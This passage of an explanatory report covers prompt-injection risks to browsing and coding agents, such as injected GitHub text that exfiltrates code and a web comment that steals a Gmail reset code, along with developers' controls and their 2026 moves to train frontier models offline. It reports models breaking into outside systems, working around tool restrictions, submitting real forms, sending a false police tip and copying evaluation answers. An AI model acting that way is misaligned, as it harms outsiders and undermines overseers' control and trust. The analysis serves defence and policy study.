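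Sherwood News described this as defending a release before fully understanding how people could misuse it. That is fair, and Anthropic more or less accepts it in its argument. The argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, but a level 2 rating has little to do with whether a web page can make an agent leak somebody's email. The model's low skill probably limited that kind of harm more than its rating did. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, where people generally score 70% to 75%.

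Anthropic gave its models more access as they improved. Ten months after advising developers to withhold logins, it began testing a browser extension that let the model act in the user's own signed-in browser.

### Codex without the internet

OpenAI started with a much stricter limit when it launched Codex, a coding agent, on 16 May 2025. Codex runs commands and edits files, so it isn't a computer-use agent, but it reads text from strangers and can act on it. Each task ran in its own container on OpenAI's servers. The container had internet access while it downloaded the user's code and any other software the task needed, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model took control.

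OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives three reasons for this:

- **Prompt injection.** Codex couldn't read a malicious web page while looking up documentation. If an injection reached it some other way, it couldn't send the user's code to an attacker.
- **Mistakes.** Codex couldn't accidentally delete data from a remote database, or send a website so many requests that it stopped working.
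- **Misuse.** A user couldn't make Codex attack a website or break into another computer.

Cutting the agent's internet connection protected it from harmful web content and also prevented it from harming websites or their users. These reasons are independent, and a developer could cut the connection for either one alone.

Some injections could still get in through the user's code or the software it depended on. OpenAI trained the model to ignore them, and the model did so in 98% of tests. The attacks OpenAI described were fairly simple, such as instructions to stop work or output "HACKED!".

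On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access during tasks, according to an update to its *Introducing Codex* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully. OpenAI has since explained that an agent may need to install software the user forgot to include, and that internet access makes new uses possible. Both reasons concern usefulness. OpenAI didn't claim that the risk had fallen, and it had had little time since the launch to learn about attacks.

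Codex's internet access remained off by default. OpenAI's documentation for this setting, *Agent internet access*, gives an example of what could go wrong, in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub and the description contains a command that sends the user's latest code change to an attacker's server. Users can restrict Codex to a list of websites and to types of request that normally only fetch data.

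Either restriction would stop the attack in the example, because the command sends data to an unlisted site using a blocked type of request. But the preset list includes GitHub and several public code libraries, where strangers can publish text, so an injection could still reach the agent even if the stolen data couldn't be sent out that way. If the user allows every website and limits only the type of request, an attacker could still send out the stolen data by putting it in a web address.

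### ChatGPT agent without memory

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could browse the web from its launch on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that clicked and typed on websites, with a research tool and a terminal for running code. It could also read connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the broader tools and larger audience made the agent riskier overall than earlier products.

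OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from a user's past conversations, whenever the agent was in use. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution against prompt injections that try to steal data from memory. OpenAI also limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets.

Test results in the same card suggest why OpenAI was cautious. When the agent used its visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. A version of Operator resisted 75% of the latter. These tests covered the model without the product's other defences. OpenAI doesn't say that the scores led it to disable memory, but a model that failed a third of the data-fetching tests was poorly suited to protecting years of personal details.

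OpenAI said it might revisit the decision on memory. The product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), list no change to that decision. Their newest entry, from August 2025, only extends the agent to organisations and universities. OpenAI has since replaced the agent with a product called ChatGPT Work.

### Controls on browser agents

Codex could be useful offline because the user's code was already in the container, but a browser agent needs the web. Developers have therefore restricted which sites these agents can visit and what they can do on their own. The table pairs each control with the attack it addresses most directly.

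| Control | How it works | Attack it is meant to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site permissions (Claude for Chrome) | The user grants or withdraws access to individual websites | Text on one site sends the agent to another, such as from a forum to the user's email | The attack and its target may be on the same permitted site |
| Blocked categories (Claude for Chrome) | The agent can't use certain kinds of site, including financial services and pirated content | An injection makes the agent move money, or waits for it on a disreputable site | An attacker can also do harm through email or an online shop |
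| Confirmations (both companies) | The agent asks before actions such as buying, publishing or sharing personal data | An injection triggers an action that the user would refuse | The user may approve without reading |
| Logged-out mode (ChatGPT Atlas) | The agent browses without the user's accounts | An injection uses the user's logins to read private data or send messages | The agent can't do tasks that need an account |
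| Supervised mode, or "Watch Mode" (ChatGPT agent) | On sensitive sites such as email or banking, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation | The agent obeys an injection while nobody is watching | A user can be present without paying attention |

Developers can also block sites for reasons other than prompt injection. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities, mainly to keep users from misusing it.

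ChatGPT agent also had a takeover mode for logging in. The user took control of the browser and typed the password while the agent took no screenshots, so the password never reached the model. Takeover mode did not protect the account itself, because the agent then continued working in the signed-in browser. The browser also stayed signed in between sessions unless the user logged out or cleared its cookies.

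How far users can rely on a limit depends on how the developer enforces it. Software can block a website regardless of what the model outputs, but OpenAI relied on training to make ChatGPT agent refuse bank transfers. In testing, the agent refused 89% of such high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for a version of Operator. Training also determined when the agent asked for confirmation, so an injection that deceived the model might keep it from asking. Zenity later bypassed a similar instruction in Atlas.

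### Whether people read confirmations

A confirmation stops an attack only if the agent asks for it and the user notices the attack. If the agent asks with probability $a$, and a user who is asked notices with probability $r$, confirmations stop a fraction $a \times r$ of attacks.

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for payments and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI ran these tests to see how the agent handled its own mistakes, so the rate could be lower when an attacker is trying to stop the agent from asking.

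Neither OpenAI's system card nor Anthropic's announcements about its Chrome extension report how often users read requests before approving them, or how often they refuse. Without that information, nobody can say how much protection confirmations provide. If users spotted only half of the harmful requests, an agent that always asked for confirmation would still carry out the other half.

The companies don't seem to count on users' full attention. OpenAI has said that frequent warnings can train people to click through them, and Watch Mode would be unnecessary if users reliably watched the agent while it worked in their email. Both points are consistent with users approving actions by habit, but neither shows how often they do.

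### Claude in Chrome from pilot to general release

Anthropic's browser extension at first required a lot of human approval and now requires much less. Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 August 2025 (PPC Land, 2025). It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and put other interested users on a waiting list. It asked for participants whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones.

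Anthropic gave two reasons for releasing an agent it knew was vulnerable. Its internal tests couldn't reproduce the full variety of people's requests and the websites they visit, and criminals keep inventing new attacks. It planned to use examples from the pilot to improve its models and classifiers. Before a wider release, it also wanted to study more kinds of attack and lower the 11.2% attack success rate.

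By default, pilot users had to give permission for each website and approve high-risk actions. They could opt into an experimental autonomous mode with fewer interruptions, though Willison noted that Anthropic didn't recommend it.

A year later, in August 2026, Anthropic made the extension available on every paid plan. By default, the action classifier now checks Claude's actions instead of the user. Users who prefer to approve actions themselves can turn this off, and a company's administrators can limit the extension to approved websites. Anthropic said that improved training, probes and classifiers made it confident enough to make these changes.

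Anthropic had met the condition it set, according to its own tests, but Zenity had meanwhile taken over accounts through an earlier version of the extension. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what it learned from the pilot or whether Claude is still blocked from financial sites.

Automatic approval could be safer than asking a person who has stopped reading the requests, because a classifier still checks each one. But it removes a check that doesn't depend on a model. A user who knows that their landlord never sends invoices by email might catch a fraud that a classifier mistakes for a normal part of the task. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the classifier with users' own decisions, so it isn't clear which makes more mistakes.

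### The retirement of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on Apple computers in October 2025, with the agent available in preview to paying users. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it planned to announce the browser's retirement on 9 July 2026 and shut it down on 9 August, less than ten months after launch.

OpenAI said it was moving the abilities of its retired Atlas browser into ChatGPT and Codex, with support for several tabs, downloads and logging in to accounts. It also offers a Chrome extension. Its statement mentions security only as a reason for users to leave a browser that might stop receiving updates, so the retirement isn't evidence that OpenAI had decided browser agents were too dangerous. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) suggests that people hadn't found the product compelling, but cites no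 figures.

The move took some access away from at least some users for a time. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site asked for a login, because it had no takeover mode. A missing login protects the user's account in the same way as logged-out mode, but nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI left takeover mode out for safety, and it may not have been ready.

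### Staged release and responsibility for the risk

The best argument for releasing an agent in stages is that it limits the damage while the developer learns. If each of the 1,000 users in Claude's pilot had run it in autonomous mode and faced one attack like those in Anthropic's test, which succeeded 11.2% of the time, about 112 would have become victims. Among a million users, there would have been about 112,000 victims. Anthropic also pointed out that other companies were already releasing browser agents, so people would be using them whether or not Anthropic released its own.

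A developer may not learn much about criminals from a small pilot. A thousand careful people who avoid their bank's website are a poor target, and attackers have little reason to study a product that hardly anyone uses. The developer could learn how people use the agent and how often it makes mistakes, but serious attacks might begin only after the general release.

Critics can also object that warnings shift responsibility to users. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it told users to weigh the tradeoffs when deciding what information to give the agent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes Altman as saying people "are going to need to learn how to use AI agents". Since February 2026, OpenAI has put an "Elevated Risk" label on features such as internet access in Codex. It admits the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features, but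 believes users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks. It plans to remove each label once security has improved enough for general use.

Users know some things that a developer doesn't, such as how sensitive their email is and whether a task is worth the risk. A programmer who turns on internet access for one project can understand the warning and limit which websites the agent can visit. For such users, a clear warning may be better than a ban.

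The argument is much weaker for the general public. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a user who asks for a restaurant that suits a group's calendars. While searching, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker. The page advises users to enable only the apps they need, avoid open-ended requests and stop the agent if something looks suspicious. But this user made a specific request that needed both the calendar and the email, and could hardly have known which restaurant page contained the comment. Watching every step might have caught the theft, but it would have removed most of the benefit of delegating the search.

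OpenAI's stricter limits worked whether or not users had read a warning. Disabling memory, for example, kept injections from stealing data from it. Such limits also make a product less useful, which helps explain why OpenAI so soon gave Codex users the option of internet access.

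## Why developers have trained agents without live internet access

When an agent practises on a live website during training, the site's owner gets no warning and no choice, unlike a user who can read a warning and decide whether to let an agent onto the internet. Anthropic kept its first computer-use model off the internet during training, and OpenAI now does the same with all its most advanced models. OpenAI says it does this because its models could harm outside systems. Anthropic cited only "safety reasons", and neither company's reported explanation includes prompt injection.

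### The decisions of 2024 and 2026

Anthropic explained its decision to train without internet access in a parenthetical remark in its October 2024 announcement. It brought up prompt injection only later, when discussing the released model, which would view screenshots from internet-connected computers. The same danger would have existed in training if Anthropic had connected the training computers to the internet, so prompt injection may have been one of the reasons for the decision, but this is an inference.

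In the announcement, Anthropic also says that its main concerns about computer use were present-day harms rather than future ones. Its "safety reasons" therefore probably had more to do with an agent submitting a form by mistake than with a model breaking into another company's systems. This is also an inference, since the passage is about computer use in general, not training.

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI said more explicitly that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", referring to its most advanced models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents in training still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but can reach only an "offline world" of stored web material. OpenAI said that training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet. It will keep the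 policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it didn't say what those safeguards would have to achieve.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's reasoning. Live access helps teach a model to browse, but it also gives a capable, misaligned agent (one whose goals differ from what its developer intended) opportunities to affect systems outside OpenAI's control. Business Standard describes the concern as unreleased models taking unapproved actions online during training. Both accounts concern what an agent might do online rather than attacks on the agent through web content.

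OpenAI had started moving training offline before it announced the policy. In its report on a July incident, OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access for some training and evaluation tasks, which suggests that other tasks had it. By 20 September it had moved frontier training offline, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a pause, although the article treats that date as the start of the new method.

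Anthropic had taken a narrower step on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes this as a limit on Anthropic's newest models, which makes it sound closer to OpenAI's policy than it was. Evaluations test a model rather than train it, and The Tribune reports no ban on live access in training. Engadget includes Google among the companies with recent incidents but doesn't mention a similar policy at Google.

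### The incidents behind the 2026 decisions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached another company's chatbot, and OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October.

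Only the September incident happened during training. The others happened in tests of hacking skill, for which the companies had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. Those incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break into a system while learning an ordinary task such as filling in forms.

Incidents during testing suggest that a model can harm a real system by mistaking it for part of an exercise. OpenAI reported a test by an outside company, Irregular, in which the model attacked a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a more ordinary mistake, in which an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Practice copies reliably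 protect outsiders only if the agent can't reach the real site when something goes wrong.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better protection against accidental connections would not have prevented those actions.

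### Stated and inferred reasons

The table lists the main reasons a developer might keep an agent offline during training. "Inferred" means the reason is plausible but doesn't appear in either company's reported explanations.

| Possible reason | Stated or inferred | Danger from a weak model | Danger from a capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent harms outsiders while it learns | Stated by OpenAI, inferred for Anthropic | Wrong clicks, unwanted forms and orders | Also break-ins and persistent attempts to get around limits |
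| Hostile pages redirect the agent | Inferred | More likely to obey, but less able to finish the attacker's task | Usually less likely to obey, but able to do more damage |
| An attacker's text affects what gets rewarded | Inferred | Possible | Possible |
| The agent leaks private data | Inferred | Data it happens to type or upload | Also data it finds for itself |
| The agent looks up answers instead of solving tasks | Inferred, though news reports mention it in connection with the incidents | Answers that a simple search turns up | Also answers on systems it has to break into |
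| The agent breaks sites' terms or overloads them | Inferred | Heavy traffic | Also paid data obtained without paying |

### Learning by trial on real sites

Reinforcement learning requires a model to try actions before it has learned which ones are good. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, says that OpenAI gave the model a set of tools and let it work out when to use each one. OpenAI then rewarded the model according to the result. By 2025 it could train agents this way on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. A real shop may pack and ship an agent's mistaken order, but an order in a simulated shop costs nothing and the developer can reset the shop afterwards.

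A very low rate of harmful actions can still produce many of them. If a training run has $N$ rollouts of $T$ actions each, and each action has a probability $p$ of harming somebody outside, the expected number of harmful actions is

$N \times T \times p$.

If a model takes one harmful action per million, a million rollouts of 50 actions each would produce an expected $1{,}000{,}000 \times 50 \times 0.000001 = 50$ harmful actions on real sites. This total doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent. They might cluster, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, and many could affect a single website.

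The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, but Anthropic has published measured figures. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and linked six of them to the three break-ins, or about 43 per million runs. The similarity to the example's 50 per million rollouts is a coincidence. The runs were hacking tests, so they were more likely to cause harm than browsing practice would be, but most of the test environments had no internet connection, so the rate among connected runs must have been higher.

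A broader search gives a much lower rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, or fewer than one per 100 million transcripts. Those incidents were serious, and the count leaves out smaller harms such as unwanted form submissions, which Anthropic reported in October. The true rate for an agent practising on live websites could therefore be much higher or lower than the rate in the example.

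The number of harmful actions is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. Two incidents from Anthropic's tests could each count as one harmful action. In one, a model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the department flagged as spam and never forwarded.

A developer could keep the agent online and try to catch harmful actions before they take effect. If monitoring stops a share $d$ of them, the expected number of harmful actions falls to $N \times T \times p \times (1 - d)$. In the example, monitoring that caught 90% would leave five harmful actions, and a developer would need to catch more than 98% to expect fewer than one. Anthropic says that, in tests, its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the cases it reported in October.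 But the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would stop new kinds of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI cites the current state of monitoring as one of its reasons for going offline.

Developers can't count on outsiders to notice the harm either. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected the intrusions before the company told them. Haiku sent its false tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

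Training can also raise the rate of harmful actions. If a model gets around a restriction and finishes its task, rewarding the result makes the model more likely to do it again. Anthropic says it is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. An offline environment would limit the damage to outsiders while the developer found and fixed the problem, although a model could still learn this habit there.

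### Hostile pages during training

A model still learning to use a computer may not have learned to ignore instructions on a web page. If it practises on the live web, an injection could make it submit a form or download a file, as could happen with a released agent. This risk is the most direct way prompt injection could justify offline training, but neither company is reported to have given it as a reason.

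Earlier findings allow a rough estimate of the danger. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection in about one of every 124,000 web addresses. If one in five of the example's 50 million actions opened a new page, the agents would read 10 million pages, and at that rate about 81 would contain an injection. The agents would obey about six of these at 8%, the highest compliance rate the researchers measured. A half-trained model might obey far more often, since the tested models had already finished training. However, many of the injections would be harmless.

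At these rates, injections already on the web look like a modest risk during training. The risk would be higher if attackers knew which sites a developer used for training. They could plant an injection there for thousands of copies of the same model to read, then watch what the agents did and revise the attack.

Developers can still expose a model to prompt injections during offline training. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content that contains them, so the model can fail without harming anybody. Offline training doesn't protect the model after release, when it starts reading live pages.

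Anthropic found in October that several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, had got around limits on some of its web-access tools to finish their tasks, although nobody had planted an instruction to do so. The limits were meant partly to block injection attacks, so an agent that works around restrictions on its own can weaken a defence against prompt injection.

### Corrupted rewards

Attackers could do more lasting damage if their text affected which actions training rewards. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model after each action by

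$\Delta\theta = \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$.

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that make up the model, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $R$ is the reward for the rollout. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, which includes every page it has read. A positive reward makes the actions in that rollout more likely.

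Suppose an agent in training must find the best-reviewed kettle, and a second language model grades its answer by reading the shop's page. A seller could add text to the page telling AI graders that only its own kettle is correct. If the grader followed that text, training would reward the agent for recommending that kettle and make it slightly more likely to trust similar pages. While an injection against a released agent affects the session in which the agent reads it, a corrupted reward changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and the developer could then pass that change on to every user of the finished model.

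One page would probably have little effect among a million rollouts, so an attacker would need to influence many rollouts or happen to affect a task that the developer repeats often. Careful grading would also reduce the risk, for example by using ordinary software to check the answer against a known result. This reason is therefore more speculative than harm to outsiders.

Stored pages still carry some risk, because a developer might save a page that already contains an attacker's text. But the attacker can't change the saved copy in response to the training, and the developer can search the collection and delete suspicious text.

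### Private data and ready-made answers

An agent in training might have access to private data, such as the developer's code or login details for its systems. With live internet access, the agent could leak this data by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Even a question to an outside chatbot, like the one OpenAI's model reached in September, gives the chatbot's operator whatever the question contains.

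There is little evidence for data leaks as a reason to train agents without live internet access. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, none of the cases it reported in October involved customer data or its internal systems. Developers can also reduce the risk while keeping agents online by filling practice accounts with invented data. The risk of leaks is a better reason to keep secrets out of the training environment than to remove internet access.

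Internet access can also spoil training by letting models look up the answers. InfoCom, citing international media, says that models broke into outside systems to look for answers while trying to complete training tasks. OpenAI's reported explanation for its policy doesn't include cheating, so the idea that cheating was a reason for the policy is still an inference.

If a model could solve 20% of its tasks unaided and find a published answer for half of the rest, it would appear to succeed on 60% of tasks, and two-thirds of its rewards would be for finding answers. The developer would overestimate the model's ability and train it to search when it should be reasoning. Models can also look up answers during tests. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, copied the answers to an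 evaluation from GitHub.

An agent with live internet access may find a published answer to its task. That is what it should do in many browsing tasks, but it is a problem when the developer wants the model to work out the answer itself. A stored collection of pages could contain the same answers, but the developer can remove them, which it can't do on somebody else's website.

### Websites' terms and traffic

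Many websites charge for automated access or forbid it in their terms of use. Search Engine Journal reports two cases in which Claude obtained public data without paying the required fee, one of them during an evaluation. An agent in training might do this repeatedly if its reward depended only on finding the data.

Large-scale training could also overwhelm a small website. If 100,000 agents opened the same page within a minute, the site would receive about 1,700 requests per second. In 2025, OpenAI gave accidental overload as one of its reasons for launching Codex without internet access, but the reported reasons for the 2026 training policy don't include overload.

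A developer could avoid overloading sites more cheaply by limiting how often its agents visit each one. Building a stored copy of the web also requires visiting sites and can raise the same questions about their terms. But it greatly reduces traffic, because agents can read a page thousands of times after a crawler saves it once.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Claude model that Anthropic trained offline in 2024 wasn't very capable, which limited the damage it could do. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations after training, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it abandoned a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Claude presumably made more such errors during training, and some could have affected other people if it had been trained on live websites.

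Agents can cause that sort of trouble without advanced hacking skills. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models but much newer than the one from 2024, was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Clumsy mistakes, obedience to injections and excessive traffic could therefore all have justified Anthropic's 2024 decision to train without live internet access.

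OpenAI's 2026 policy also responds to what newer models do when something blocks their task. OpenAI reported that previous models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment. This persistence, combined with the ability to find security flaws, makes an internet connection much more dangerous. OpenAI's argument about capable, misaligned agents hardly applies to Anthropic's 2024 model, whose computer use Anthropic called slow and often error-prone.

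Offline training was also easier for Anthropic in 2024. Its model practised on programs such as a calculator and a text editor, which don't need the internet, so it could learn almost as much on a disconnected computer. OpenAI is training models for agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for people, so it had to build a substitute for the web before it could train them offline.

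### The costs of isolation

According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in October that fully separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He called this a huge overhead and wasn't sure that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

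Adler was describing a completely isolated data centre, whereas OpenAI's policy restricts what its agents can reach. OpenAI says it strictly limits the resources each agent may use and designs those limits to hold even if the agent tries to get past them. Such limits don't obviously require researchers to move to Iowa, so his objection applies only partly to OpenAI's policy.

Restricting internet access instead of removing it leaves more connections to defend. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. It then used its own agents to look for weaknesses, and Business Standard reports that they found some in almost all of those services. OpenAI has since fixed flaws and tightened its restrictions. It says the agents found no route to the internet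 that they could easily use without its monitors noticing, but this does not guarantee that no such route exists.

Researchers' everyday work makes the boundary harder to maintain. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. Any of those changes could open a connection by mistake. If researchers made 1,000 changes a week and one in 10,000 opened a connection, there would be a new opening about every ten weeks. The engineer said that isolating a model is not as simple as critics think, but still considered the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

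OpenAI has not published a total cost. In August, it said stricter standards for its research environments had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that investigating the Hugging Face incident had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That estimate doesn't include the new environments, the delays, or the computing power OpenAI has reserved for continuous testing.

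Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer, because isolation burdens the developer while much of the benefit goes to website owners who may never learn that they were at risk. A competitor that keeps its agents online avoids that burden and may train its models faster. Even if one company isolates its agents, outsiders remain exposed to other companies' models. According to InfoCom, Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached another company's systems during testing.

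Still, a developer that causes an incident suffers some of the damage itself. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and both pauses delayed its research. Offline training could be worthwhile for a single company if it prevents enough of these interruptions, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether it does.

In October, an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet as an initial default. It also proposed an international body to set standards for containing such models, and public reporting when containment fails. If every leading developer followed the same standard, none would lose ground to competitors by isolating its models. They would still have to pay for the isolation, which might be harder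 for smaller companies than for OpenAI.

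## How an agent learns to browse without the live internet

An agent that trains without the internet can practise on substitutes such as simple programs, working copies of websites, stored pages, and language models that imitate a search engine. In the closest comparison so far, a small agent trained on copied websites finished at least as many tasks on live websites as an agent trained on live ones. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for prompt injection.

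### Local programs and copied websites

A practice setting has to respond to the agent's actions, return to its starting state, and let the developer check whether the agent succeeded. A text editor on a disconnected computer can do this with few resources. For example, the developer can ask the agent to change a heading, compare the saved file with the correct version, and restore the original for the next attempt.

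Websites are harder to copy because much of what they do happens on their owners' servers. WebArena, an early solution introduced by Zhou, Xu and colleagues in 2023, runs working versions of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a few other sites on the researcher's own machines. Software checks the state of the site after each task. But WebArena covers very few sites and takes a lot of work to reset.

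Later projects copied well-known commercial websites. REAL, by Garg and colleagues (2025), has 11 copies, in which the agent starts out signed in. *WebHarbor* (2026) has 153, including versions of Airbnb, Amazon and YouTube, and its 57 contributors built them in about five months:

1. Contributors choose tasks, such as comparing the two cheapest cultural tours in New York and booking one for three guests. The tasks determine which pages and data the copy needs, since nobody could rebuild the whole of Airbnb.
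2. A coding agent explores the real site and builds a working version with its own database and images.
3. The coding agent attempts the tasks, adds whatever is missing and tries again.
4. A person compares the copy with the original and carries out each task. A site typically goes through two or three rounds of review, at one to two hours each.

Humans review the sites because many have flaws. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow features.

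Before each attempt, the system copies a frozen database into a fresh one. This reset takes about seven seconds. After the attempt, software compares the database with its starting state. The agent passes a booking task only if the right booking exists and nothing unrelated has changed.

Other projects automate more of the work. Chae, Park and Ritter, in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), gave a coding agent screenshots of a real site and had it write and debug a working imitation. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) builds each invented site as a finite-state machine, a complete list of the site's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, so software can verify a solution without a person or a language model judging it.

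### Stored pages and OpenAI's "offline world"

A developer can also record a real website and play it back. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Apple did this. An agent browses a site while software saves every request and the response to it. When another agent later clicks the same link, the software returns the saved response instead of contacting the site.

Playing back saved web traffic often fails, because many requests contain a timestamp or session code that changes on every visit, so the new request doesn't match the saved one. Kar and colleagues therefore replay each session, find the parts that changed and write rules for ignoring them. They then disconnect the network and keep the recording only if an agent can still finish the task. This produced 15,600 stored environments, all limited to tasks an existing agent could already do.

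Playback works better for reading than for buying, because if an agent orders a product that nobody ordered during the recording, there is no saved response to return. Kar and colleagues had a coding agent invent about 2,800 more sites for tasks like this, which store changes such as the contents of a basket in the browser. *MintAct* (2026), a later agent, used invented sites of this kind for its reinforcement learning in web browsing.

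OpenAI's "offline world" also relies on stored pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI uses simulated internet environments too, which would make sense for applications that have to respond to new input. There are no reports of OpenAI saying how it scores agents in this setting or how well they later perform on live sites.

ChatGPT's offline web search, a separate OpenAI product that also uses stored pages, gives some idea of the likely gaps. OpenAI warns that the search's coverage and freshness vary by site, language and region. The training collection may be better, but any stored copy of the web will be more complete for some places than for others.

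### Fixed, simulated and live search

In three experiments from 2025, models learned to search for information and answer questions without clicking through websites. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model wrote queries, read the passages that came back, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% correct across seven sets of questions, compared with 30.4% when it simply received passages retrieved for each question.

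*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a second language model during training. This simulator was given the correct answer and could write useful or unhelpful documents, and the share of unhelpful ones rose as training went on. In tests with Google's real search engine, an agent trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as one trained with real searches, and an agent trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did slightly better. About 64,000 queries cost $70.80 in computing with the larger simulator, compared with $586.70 through a commercial search service.

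*DeepResearcher* (2025), by Zheng, Fu and colleagues, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on live searches and live pages. The model beat agents trained on a fixed collection by up to 7.2 percentage points, which its developers took as evidence that real web access matters.

*ZeroSearch* is the better evidence on this question because it changed the source of the search results and kept the rest of the training much the same. *DeepResearcher* compared its agent with other teams' agents, which also differed in their training questions and methods, and its "up to" figure is the largest gap on any test. An agent that learns to write good queries from invented documents may still be unable to fill in a form.

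*DynaWeb* (2026) extends simulation to browsing through model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns partly from a model's predictions of what its actions would do. Wrong predictions could teach the agent false things about how websites behave, so it also needs testing on real websites.

### Anthropic's OSWorld result

Anthropic's 2024 model is the best-known example of an agent applying skills from offline training to new tasks. After training on only a few simple programs, it scored 14.9% on OSWorld, nearly double the next-best system's 7.7% but far below the 70% to 75% that people generally score. Anthropic said it was surprised by how quickly the model generalised.

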